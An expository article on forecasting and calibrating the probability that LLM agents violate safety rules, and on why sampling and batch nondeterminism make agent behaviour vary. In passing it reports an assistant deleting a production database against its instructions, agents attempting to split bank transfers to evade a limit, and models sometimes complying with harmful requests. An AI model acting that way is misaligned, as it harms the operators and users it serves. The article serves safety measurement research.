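# Calibrating predictions of what LLM agents will do, and why random outputs complicate safety guarantees

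## What is predicted, and what it means for the prediction to be calibrated

A large language model (LLM) is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text and continues the text by drawing from those probabilities. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a payment system, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. One turn of the loop is a step, and one complete execution of a task is a run. Companies already let agents change code, issue refunds and edit databases, and some of those runs go badly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this.

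The same agent can act differently each time it receives the same task, partly because of those random draws. One clean run therefore does not guarantee that the next will be clean, and a developer can honestly offer at most a probability. That probability is useful if it refers to a precisely defined event and comes from a calibrated set of predictions, meaning that events given a probability of, say, 10% happen about 10% of the time.

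*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent whose owner asks it to prepare dinner. The agent puts water on to boil and, while the water heats, is asked to fetch a package from the front porch. The safety rule is that the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The agent might turn the stove off before going out in one run and, in another run from the same starting point, leave it on and stay out for more than ten minutes. A violation is an event, defined beforehand, in which the agent breaks a stated safety rule, so the second run contains one.

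### Five things to fix before the number means anything

The statement "There is a 5% chance that the agent leaves the stove unattended" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the rule, the time horizon, the population of tasks, the information available when the prediction is made, and whether anyone will intervene.

The rule's everyday wording leaves some cases undecided, such as whether two absences of six minutes add up to one of twelve, or whether a burner on its lowest setting is "on". Wang and colleagues have a domain expert decide by marking certain states as unsafe, and the rule then requires that a run never enter one of them. This works where sensors can detect those states. Rules that depend on meaning, such as a ban on sharing confidential text, require interpreting the text. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses automatic checks for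 whatever the tool records can prove and a second language model as judge for the rest. It excludes from the denominator any run that the judge cannot resolve and that shows no other violation, which raises the violation rate (the share of runs that contain a violation). If 8 of 100 runs contain a violation and 10 others are unresolved, the rate is 8% with the unresolved runs included and 8.9% without them.

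The check should cover the entire run, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends, because an agent can cook a good dinner and still do something unsafe along the way. The violation rate also leaves out severity, so a pot boiled dry and a house fire each count as one violation. Rabanser and colleagues measure risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations. They keep this measure out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

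A definition of the predicted event must specify whether blocked attempts count. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, built a simulated bank in which no transfer may exceed 1,000 dollars and no agent may split a payment to get round the limit. One version of the bank blocked forbidden transfers, and the other recorded them but let them go through. The prompts applied several kinds of pressure, including "Complexity", where the agent had to do some arithmetic before paying. In that condition, the model Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82% of cases and completed them in 41%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the blocking suppressed nearly half of the unsafe behaviour, and that counting only visible harm understates the risk.

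The distinction is sound, but these two figures are weak support for it. The paper reports 50 runs per stressor in each version of the bank, and 41% of 50 would be 20.5 runs. The figure could instead be 41 of the 100 runs across both versions, but in one version no forbidden transfer could complete whatever the agent did. If so, all 41 completions came from the 50 runs in the permissive bank, which is 82%, the same as the attempt rate. The gap between the two figures would then come entirely from including the 50 runs where completion was impossible in the denominator.

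A kitchen gas valve that closes whenever the agent walks out would reduce completed violations to zero, but the agent might still attempt them just as often. Someone insuring the house needs the rate of completed violations, while someone about to install the same agent in a kitchen without the valve needs the rate of attempts. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* counts only executed actions, so its rates are the kind the insurer needs.

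The horizon is the number of steps, runs or units of time that a prediction covers. If an agent has a 1% chance of a violation per dinner and the dinners are independent, its chance of at least one violation in 100 dinners is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

The population of tasks matters at least as much. In the simulated bank, Llama 3.1 broke or tried to break the same rule in 12% of cases when the prompt described an emergency and in 85% when it described the transfer as an internal adjustment. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a study that models how risk builds up during a run, found that agents were more prone to violations in communication and data-handling tasks than in technical ones. An overall rate is thus a weighted average, and the choice of tasks sets the weights. If the household agent breaks the stove rule on 2% of quiet evenings and 20% of evenings with an errand, its overall violation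 rate is 3.8% when one evening in ten has an errand and 11% when every other evening does.

Statisticians call this difficulty the reference class problem. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) illustrates it with Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. We could reasonably measure his risk of failing by his failure rate on other exams or by other students' failure rate on the statistics exam, and the two rates will typically differ. A single run of the household agent likewise belongs to many classes, including all runs by this agent and all runs with a lit stove and an errand.

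The information available to a forecaster depends on when the forecast is made. Before the run, there may be only the instruction, while later forecasts can also use the history of the run. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Their monitor, a program that estimates risk during the run, puts the probability of remaining safe at 0.86, which means a 14% probability of a violation. A forecast of 3% made before the owner spoke would not contradict that estimate, because it would be based on less information.

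In the example, the monitor's threshold is 0.9. Because 0.86 is below that, the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt, and the agent may then turn off the stove. The 14% could therefore be a prediction of what will happen, or of what would have happened without the warning. Medical researchers have worked out how to make this distinction for patients who may start a treatment after their risk has been estimated. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) separates four risks that doctors tend to confuse. In the table, $T$ is the time of the bad event, $V$ is the time when treatment (here, intervention) starts, $h$ is the horizon, and $X$ is the information at the time of prediction.

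| Risk | Formula | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| The event, with interventions happening as usual | $P(T \le h \mid X)$ | The agent breaks the ten-minute rule, warned or not |
| The event or an intervention, whichever comes first | $P(\min(T,V) \le h \mid X)$ | The agent breaks the rule or receives a warning |
| The event before any intervention | $P(T \le h,\ T < V \mid X)$ | The agent breaks the rule and no warning preceded it |
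| The event in a world without interventions | $P(T^{V=\infty} \le h \mid X)$ | The agent breaks the rule with the monitor switched off |

Only the risk without interventions can guide a decision to intervene. The other three risks stay accurate as long as interventions follow the same pattern as in the data used to estimate them, so a forecast that changes the pattern makes itself inaccurate. Van Geloven and colleagues call this the prediction paradox. Wang and colleagues learn their model from runs recorded before deployment and do not update it while the monitor runs, so their 14% is best read as a risk without intervention. If the warnings work, fewer than 14% of them will be followed by violations, and simply counting those violations will make good forecasts look too high. Testing the 14% fairly requires runs in which the monitor records its forecast and nobody acts on it.

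With all five things fixed, the claim about the stove might be that the agent has a 14% probability of breaking the ten-minute rule before the run ends, if nothing interrupts it. This probability applies to evenings drawn from those the household actually has, given what the monitor can observe when the agent reaches the kitchen door.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Write $Y = 1$ if the run contains a violation within the horizon and $Y = 0$ if it does not, and let $\hat p$ be the forecast. The forecasts are calibrated if

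$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid \hat p = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that the forecaster uses. As a count: collect 100 runs that each received a forecast of 10%, and about 10 of them should contain a violation. "About" covers a good deal. If the runs are independent, the number of violations has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 3$, so anything from 4 to 16 would be unremarkable even for a perfect forecaster.

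Much of the research on agents applies this definition to task success rather than to violations. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) let $Y = 1$ stand for success at the task, and Rabanser and colleagues ask agents how confident they are that they succeeded. But an agent can cook a good dinner after leaving the stove unattended for half an hour, or ruin the dinner without leaving the kitchen, so good calibration about success is not evidence of good calibration about violations. When a forecaster makes predictions at several checkpoints during a run, Lin and colleagues require calibration at each checkpoint separately, and this requirement also applies to predicting violations. If the predictions are pooled, those that are too low late in the run can cancel out those that are too high early on.

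Calibration is also easy to achieve with uninformative forecasts. Suppose that 10 of every 100 evenings end in a violation. A forecaster who assigns 10% to every evening is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the owner decide which evening to supervise. Dawid makes the same point with a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who always announces 50% is calibrated, and so is one who announces 0% or 100% and is never wrong. The two differ in resolution, the degree to which forecasts distinguish risky cases from safe ones. Dawid's remedy is to require calibration within subsets too. On odd-numbered days it either always rains or never does, so the constant 50% forecast is miscalibrated on those days.

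An errand arrives on 50 of the 100 evenings, and 9 of those end in a violation. Of the 50 evenings without an errand, 1 does. A forecaster who knows only that the task is dinner gives every evening a 10% chance of a violation. A forecaster who also sees whether an errand has arrived gives 18% to evenings with an errand and 2% to the rest. Both are calibrated, even though their forecasts for the same evening differ, because they have different information. Dawid shows that among the cases to which the less informed forecaster gives 10%, the better informed forecaster's probabilities must average 10%, as 18% and 2% do here. He also shows that two forecasters who use the same information, and who stay calibrated on every subset that information can pick out, must agree in the long run. But he denies that a single case has a true risk independent of any information. The violation probability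 of a run is likewise always relative to what the forecaster knew.

### Two scores

Forecasts rarely repeat exactly, so in practice people sort them into bins of similar values. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between forecast and frequency over those bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar y_b - \bar p_b\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ is their average forecast, and $\bar y_b$ is the share of those runs that contain a violation. The result depends on the choice of bins. More fundamentally, ECE measures only calibration, so the constant forecaster gets a perfect score of zero.

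The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome coded 0 or 1, and lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

It is a proper score, which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts. If the forecasts take values $p_k$, each on $n_k$ runs with an observed violation rate $\bar y_k$, and $\bar y$ is the violation rate over all the runs, then

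$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - \bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar y_k - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y\,(1-\bar y)}_{\text{base rate}}$$

The "reliability" term measures calibration error, so it is zero for calibrated forecasts. Despite its name, it does not measure how dependable the agent is. The base-rate term depends only on how common violations are, so no forecaster can change it. For the 100 evenings, it is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$.

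| Forecaster | Forecasts | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10% always | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Sees the errand | 18% with, 2% without | 0 | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.0836 |
| Sees the errand and exaggerates | 40% with, 0% without | 0.12 | 0.0244 | 0.0064 | 0.1080 |
| Crystal ball | 100% for the 10 violations, else 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0 |

The exaggerating forecaster knows more than the constant one but scores worse, which recalibration can fix. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the terms by comparing the issued forecasts with a recalibrated version, in which each forecast is replaced by the frequency with which the event followed it. Replacing 40% with 18% and 0% with 2% lowers the score from 0.1080 to 0.0836, and this drop is the reliability term. The resolution term is the difference between 0.0836 and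 the constant forecaster's 0.0900. Changing the numbers given to the same two groups can't increase it; that requires better information, as Bröcker (2008) proves for proper scores in general in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*.

Seeing the errand lets a forecaster separate evenings whose risks differ ninefold, but it improves the Brier score by only 7%. Brier scores become more misleading as violations become rarer. If one run in 1,000 contains a violation, a constant forecast of 0.1% earns a Brier score of about 0.001, which looks excellent but reflects only the base rate. Brier scores can therefore be used to compare forecasters on the same runs, but rarely to compare results from different papers.

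Measurements on real agents also show that calibration and resolution don't always improve together. Rabanser and colleagues had 15 models rate their confidence after finishing tasks from two benchmarks, τ-bench (customer service) and GAIA (general assistance such as web research). Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. The models' ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, which is closely related to resolution, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. The event was again task success, so these results leave open whether the same difference appears for violations.

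### Randomness in the agent and ignorance of its rate

A forecast of 10% involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the agent's behaviour. Even an owner who knew that the agent breaks the stove rule on 10% of evenings could not say whether it will do so tonight. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the rate, as when the owner has watched only a few evenings. Test runs reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. The standard error of an estimated rate is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$ for a true rate $q$ and $n$ independent runs. At a true rate of 10%, it is 3 percentage points after 100 runs and 0.3 points after 10,000, but the chance that the agent breaks the rule on the next evening is still 10%.

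If $q$ is unknown and $m$ is its expected value, the variance of the next outcome divides exactly:

$$m(1-m) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{randomness}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(q)}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

If an agent's violation rate is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, the right forecast for tonight is 10%, the same as for an agent known to violate the rule in 10% of evenings. But over 100 independent evenings, the agent with the known rate has about one chance in 38,000 of never violating the rule, while the agent with the uncertain rate has about one in two. A violation probability for a single run can therefore be correct and still be a poor basis for a decision about a fleet of agents.

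Estimating risk from samples involves both kinds. In *ProbGuard* (a different system from that of Wang and colleagues, despite the name), Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) study single chatbot answers rather than agents. They stop a model after its first few words, let it continue 16 times, and use the share of unsafe continuations as the risk estimate. If the true risk is 10%, all 16 continuations are safe about 19% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero. More continuations would reduce that error but would not make any single answer more predictable. Huang and colleagues also score their predictor against these estimated shares rather than single outcomes. Their best Brier scores, such as 0.0141 for one model and dataset, therefore leave out much of the randomness that an ordinary Brier score includes, so the two are not comparable.

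Whether uncertainty counts as randomness or ignorance depends on what the forecaster knows. To someone who cannot see the errand, the difference between 18% and 2% evenings is part of the randomness. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), a position paper, argues that the dichotomy is too simple for agents. Lin and colleagues give a reason: an agent facing a noisy tool can query it again and so reduce uncertainty that looked irreducible a step earlier. There may not even be a fixed rate to discover. Dawid supposes that each examination Karl fails lowers his confidence and makes the next failure more likely, in which case his long-run failure rate is determined only as he takes the examinations. An agent that carries memories from one run to the next could behave the same way, and more test runs reduce ignorance about a rate only if that rate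 stays fixed.

### What calibration of violation probabilities requires

- A rule precise enough to code every run as 0 or 1, with a decision on whether attempts count and on what happens to unresolved cases.
- The same horizon in the forecast and in the count.
- Test runs drawn from the population of tasks for which the forecaster makes the claim.
- Forecasts recorded before the outcome, from information available at that moment, and scored separately for each checkpoint.
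- The same practice of intervention during the test as in the claim; for a risk without intervention, nobody acts on the forecasts during the test.
- An agent whose behaviour does not shift between the test and the period that the forecast covers.
- Enough runs at each forecast level to tell, say, 10% from 5%.

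## Why the same agent acts differently on the same task

Suppose the household agent receives the same request to fetch a package on two evenings, with the same pot on the same burner, and turns the stove off on only one of them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the possible causes of such a difference by where they arise: the random draw of each word, the arithmetic on the server, the text that the agent's software assembles for the model, the code that turns the model's output into an action, and the tools and surroundings that respond. An engineer who wants to repeat a run exactly has to hold each of these constant in a different way, and often cannot control all of them.

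### The random draw

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

The developer sets the temperature $T$. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the token with the highest logit, and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal use a toy customer-support agent that has four possible next tokens:

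| Next token | Logit | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.50 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.00 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.00 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. At $T = 1$, a number below 0.637 selects the order lookup, one from 0.637 up to 0.839 selects escalation, and so on. The software appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation, so each token affects the probabilities of all later ones.

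The rate of a rare action therefore depends heavily on the temperature, which is set outside the model. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 makes a denial about a hundred times as likely. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, and keeping only the three most likely tokens here would make a denial impossible. A violation rate measured with one set of sampling settings may be wrong for an agent that uses different ones.

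The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that computes a sequence of numbers from a starting number called the seed. With the same seed, text and probabilities, the model produces the same tokens every time. The seed fixes the draws, but the probabilities set the range of draws that selects each option. In the table above, a draw of 0.70 selects escalation. If a small change in the conversation raised the probability of a lookup from 63.7% to 71%, the same draw would select the lookup.

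### Why temperature zero is not enough

Softmax divides the logits by the temperature, so it is undefined at a temperature of zero. Software usually handles that setting by choosing the token with the highest logit. This method, called greedy decoding, involves no random draw, but the output can still vary because the logits vary slightly between runs.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits computes the logit for "turn off the stove" by adding 2.50 and four contributions of 0.004. If it starts from 2.50, the first addition gives 2.504, which rounds back to 2.50. The other three contributions are lost in the same way, so the total stays at 2.50. If it adds the small numbers first, they make 0.016, and the total of 2.516 rounds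 to 2.52. If the logit for "go to the porch" is 2.51 either way, the agent walks out and leaves the stove on with the first order of addition, but turns the stove off with the second.

At a temperature of 1, this difference would hardly matter. If these were the only two tokens, the probability of turning off the stove would be 49.75% with one order and 50.25% with the other. With greedy decoding, the agent would never turn off the stove with the first order and always turn it off with the second.

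The order of additions can change between two identical requests because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The low-level routines that run on graphics processors (GPUs), called kernels, add in a fixed order for a given input size, but they split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. They lack batch invariance, the property that a request gets the same result whatever else shares its batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects, for ordinary use of a language model, the common explanation that GPUs do many additions in parallel and combine them in whatever order they finish. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gives identical results to the last bit.

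Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a near-tie between two words. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same model on the same question, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The first pair implies a gap of 0.125 between the logits. The model ran in bf16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step could have closed the gap.

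Such flips are rare for any one token. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) had a small model make 32,640 next-token choices, first processing each text alone and then in batches of 32. Only 62 choices changed, or 0.19%, and all 62 were among the 4.3% of choices where the two highest logits differed by less than 0.05. Repeating the choices without batching changed none. But if each token in a 500-token answer had an independent 0.19% chance of flipping, the answer would have a 61% chance of containing at least one flip.

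A seed cannot prevent these flips, and a customer of a hosted model has no control over who else is using the server. Operators who run their own models have several remedies:

- **Batch-invariant kernels** always add in the same order. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 to 55 seconds with the deterministic version. The serving system SGLang has adopted the method, as described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).
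- **Checking afterwards** avoids slowing every request. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found that when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, SGLang's output fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second for all eleven together. Their system generates tokens the fast way, recomputes them in blocks of fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token if the two versions differ. More than half of the requests never had to go back.
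- **32-bit arithmetic** (fp32) makes rounding errors much smaller. Yuan and colleagues keep the model's weights in 16 bits to save memory and do the calculations in 32.
- **Additional training** can widen the gap between the two highest logits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty reduced the share of answers that changed with batching from 53.8% to 38.1%, at a cost of 1.3 to 2.9 points of accuracy, so most of the problem remained.

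A developer who tests texts of only one length can wrongly conclude that a setup is already repeatable. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens it caused small numerical changes in about half of the same model's choices at two of the three batch sizes.

### Context, parsing and tools

The model's input contains much more than the user's request. The agent's software may add earlier messages, stored memories, search results, a list of tools and the current date. A search of the household agent's memory might return a note about a burnt pot one evening but not the next. The model would then receive two different inputs, so its output could differ even with a fixed seed. Saving the complete input and sending it again removes this source of variation, provided the developer logged everything the model received.

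After the model answers, other code turns the text into an action. That code may reject a badly formatted command, ask the model to try again, or fall back on a default if the answer takes too long. If a command to turn off a stove is missing a bracket, the way the code handles errors determines whether the stove is turned off. Reusing the random seed can reproduce the missing bracket, but not a network delay that left no time for a retry. An exact replay also needs the same version of the code, the same rules for checking commands and the same timing.

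Tools add variation because the world changes between runs. A database gains new rows, a web page goes offline, or the owner answers a question differently. Testers can replace live tools with recorded responses, but a recording covers only the calls made in the original run. If the agent makes a different call, the tester has to simulate the response, and the simulation may be wrong. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) adds that outside sources may return false or deliberately malicious data, and that testers rarely examine this form of manipulation.

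Replaying a run from its logs, including the model's recorded outputs, reproduces every step. This is useful for investigating an accident, but the replay never calls the model again, so it provides no evidence about what the agent would do next time.

### How a small difference grows

A different token may only change the wording of a chatbot's answer, but it can change an agent's action. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of two similar-looking database queries, one that selects customers whose status is "active" and one that selects "active" or "pending". The agent gets back a different list of customers from each query and continues from there.

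Suppose an agent makes ten decisions in a run, each with an independent 1% chance of departing from the agent's usual path. The chance of at least one departure is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. With 50 decisions, it is about 39%. Most departures may be harmless, such as checking the mail before doing the laundry. These figures don't measure the chance of a violation, which depends on which departures lead to one.

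Once two outputs for the same request differ, they seldom match again. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. In most of the cases they plot, the two outputs matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, then usually differed again almost immediately. This comparison overstates how much the meaning changes, because it goes position by position and one extra word shifts everything after it. But an agent reads its own earlier output before each step, and even a paraphrase can change the probabilities of later tokens.

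### How much behaviour varies in tests

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement of how agents' task success varies. The study had agents repair software faults from SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real problems with automatic tests. It ran all twelve combinations of three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings ten times on every problem, for 60,000 runs in all. Depending on the combination, the best of the ten identical attempts at the benchmark solved 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points more of the problems than the worst. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this gap. The runs usually diverged early, often within the first few percent of their tokens.

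Scores differ by only a few percentage points between runs because averaging over 500 problems hides most of the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of problems on a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time. On the remaining 37.4%, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. If it had had the same 34.4% chance on every problem, it would have solved 88% at least once and 0.5% every time, so the problems also differed greatly in difficulty. A violation rate could likewise stay nearly constant over a large set of tasks while individual runs remain hard to predict.

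The most detailed evidence on safety behaviour comes from single prompts to chatbots. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A second language model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the flip rate, which is the share of prompts whose five responses at a given temperature were not all labelled the same.

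| Temperature | Mean | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 19.4% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

Some of the flips at temperature zero came from inconsistent labelling. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 prompts, but the judge assigned mixed labels to 9 of them, so the judge caused at least 9 of that model's 81 flips. Flips also include changes between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen pooled all temperatures and counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

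Larsen also measures how often a single test gives the wrong label. For Llama 3.1 8B, with all temperatures pooled, a single response disagreed with the majority of the 20 responses for 7.5% of prompts (the paper's discussion gives 7.6%). At temperature zero, the error rate was 1.3%.

The majority label is the wrong standard for estimating violations. If a model complies with a harmful request in 3 of 20 responses, the majority label is "refusal", and a single test that ends in a refusal counts as correct. The estimated violation probability is still 15%, and someone who asked ten times would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Larsen found 454 prompt-model combinations with at least one instance of full compliance. Among these, the median expected number of attempts to get full compliance was two.

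Stability also doesn't guarantee safety, because a model that complies with a harmful request every time has a flip rate of zero. The models complied least often at temperature 1, where their responses were least stable, although Larsen suspects that some of those responses were incoherent.

Numerical differences also affect the programs that monitor a model. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, and developers use probes as monitors because they need little compute. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three models at one batch size and tested them with other batch sizes and number formats. When both runs processed the same prompt, only 0.076% of the probes' classifications changed. During text generation, the classification changed in 12.9% of cases where the two runs had produced different tokens, and in at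 most 0.15% where the tokens matched. In the bf16 number format, a quarter of the generated texts differed by the 20th token after the batch size changed.

Most of the instability therefore comes from the text the probe reads, and a verdict that changes with the text may be correct. Verdicts changed about equally in both directions, so overall accuracy barely moved. A monitor's calibration could likewise look the same in two tests while its forecasts for particular runs differed. However, Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam messages, so the size of the effect for violations is unknown.

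### Should developers remove the randomness?

Thinking Machines Lab regards numerical nondeterminism as a defect that engineers should fix. It criticises the view that a little more randomness does no harm in a system that is already probabilistic. Among its reasons are that nondeterminism makes scientific results harder to reproduce and that it can disrupt reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers. If the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities, the model in effect learns from a slightly different model's answers. In the lab's experiment, training collapsed partway through when this mismatch was left uncorrected, but ran smoothly when the calculations were identical.

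*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues against making determinism the default. It argues that a language model represents a distribution of possible answers, and that testing one fixed answer per prompt hides rare dangerous ones. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt 2% of the time when it samples, greedy decoding will probably return the same safe answer in all 100 tests, while 100 independent tests with sampling have an 87% chance of revealing the danger. The paper reports that deterministic tests underestimated such risks in its experiments.

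This is a good argument against testing an agent with greedy decoding if it will sample in use, but not against batch-invariant kernels. Those kernels make the probabilities repeatable without changing how the agent samples from them. With them, a tester can run the agent with 100 different seeds, see the range of answers, and then reproduce any dangerous one exactly. Joshi and colleagues distinguish identical output from a stable distribution of outputs, and batch-invariant kernels help with both.

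Deploying an agent with greedy decoding can make it perform worse. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. An attacker gains nothing by repeating a request that a fully repeatable agent has refused but, as Joshi and colleagues point out, an attack that works once against such an agent will keep working. Whichever settings the developer chooses for deployment, the test should use the same ones.

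### A repeatable agent would still need a probability

Suppose engineers removed every source of randomness inside the agent, so that the same context always led to the same action. By context, I mean everything the agent receives during a run, including the tools' responses. Let $r(c)$ be the probability of a violation in context $c$. The violation rate over the contexts that the agent meets is the average

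$$q = \mathbb{E}[\,r(C)\,].$$

If an agent always acts the same way in the same context, every $r(c)$ is 0 or 1, but the average across contexts can stay the same. One household agent might have a 10% chance of breaking the stove rule in each of 100 equally common contexts. Another might always break it in 10 of them and never in the other 90. An owner who doesn't know which context will come up tonight should give both agents a 10% probability of breaking the rule.

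The two agents need different tests. Running the random agent 50 times in one context gives a rough estimate of its violation rate there. Rerunning the repeatable agent in the same context adds nothing, so the tester has to try new contexts to learn more. An interval around its estimated violation rate must therefore be based on the number of different contexts rather than the number of runs.

In principle, someone could predict the repeatable agent perfectly by running a copy of it first, but they would need the full context in advance, including what the owner will say while the water heats and when the doorbell will ring. Even saying "grab the package" instead of "fetch the package" could change what the agent does. Small differences in wording and timing can therefore make a repeatable agent's actions vary, as random draws do for an agent that samples. Joshi and colleagues report that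 models which seemed perfectly reliable on standard prompts failed substantially more often when the prompts were paraphrased or reordered. The agent's violation rate would also still depend on the mix of tasks.

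## Estimating how often an agent violates a rule from repeated runs

To estimate how often an agent violates a rule, a tester samples tasks from the population the estimate is meant to cover. The tester runs the agent one or more times on each task, using the same settings it will have when deployed, and records whether each run contains a violation. The estimated rate is the share of runs with a violation, and an interval around it gives the range of rates compatible with the data.

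The choice of tasks has the least theory behind it. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, find no widely accepted standard for when a set of agent tests is sufficient. Developers instead use rules of thumb, such as covering known edge cases or grouping similar user queries. If the stove agent's tests include no evenings with an errand, the estimated violation rate applies only to evenings without one, even if its interval is very narrow.

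### From a count to an interval

Suppose that each run uses a different task, drawn at random. The runs are then independent trials with the same violation rate $q$, even if some tasks are much riskier than others, because chance decides which tasks come up. The number of violations $X$ in $n$ runs follows the binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(X = k) = \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

The Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, contains every rate under which the observed count $x$ would not be too surprising. Its lower limit $q_L$ and upper limit $q_U$ solve

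$$\sum_{k=x}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q_L^k (1-q_L)^{n-k} = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k} q_U^k (1-q_U)^{n-k} = \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ this is a 95% interval, which for 3 violations in 100 runs goes from 0.6% to 8.5%. A tester would see three or fewer violations only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 8.5%, and three or more only 2.5% of the time if it were 0.6%.

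The upper limit falls below the true rate only when the count is so low that, at the true rate, the probability of a count that low or lower is under $\alpha/2$. Such counts occur with a probability of less than $\alpha/2$. By the same argument, the lower limit is above the true rate with a probability of less than $\alpha/2$, so the interval misses the true rate with a probability of at most $\alpha$.

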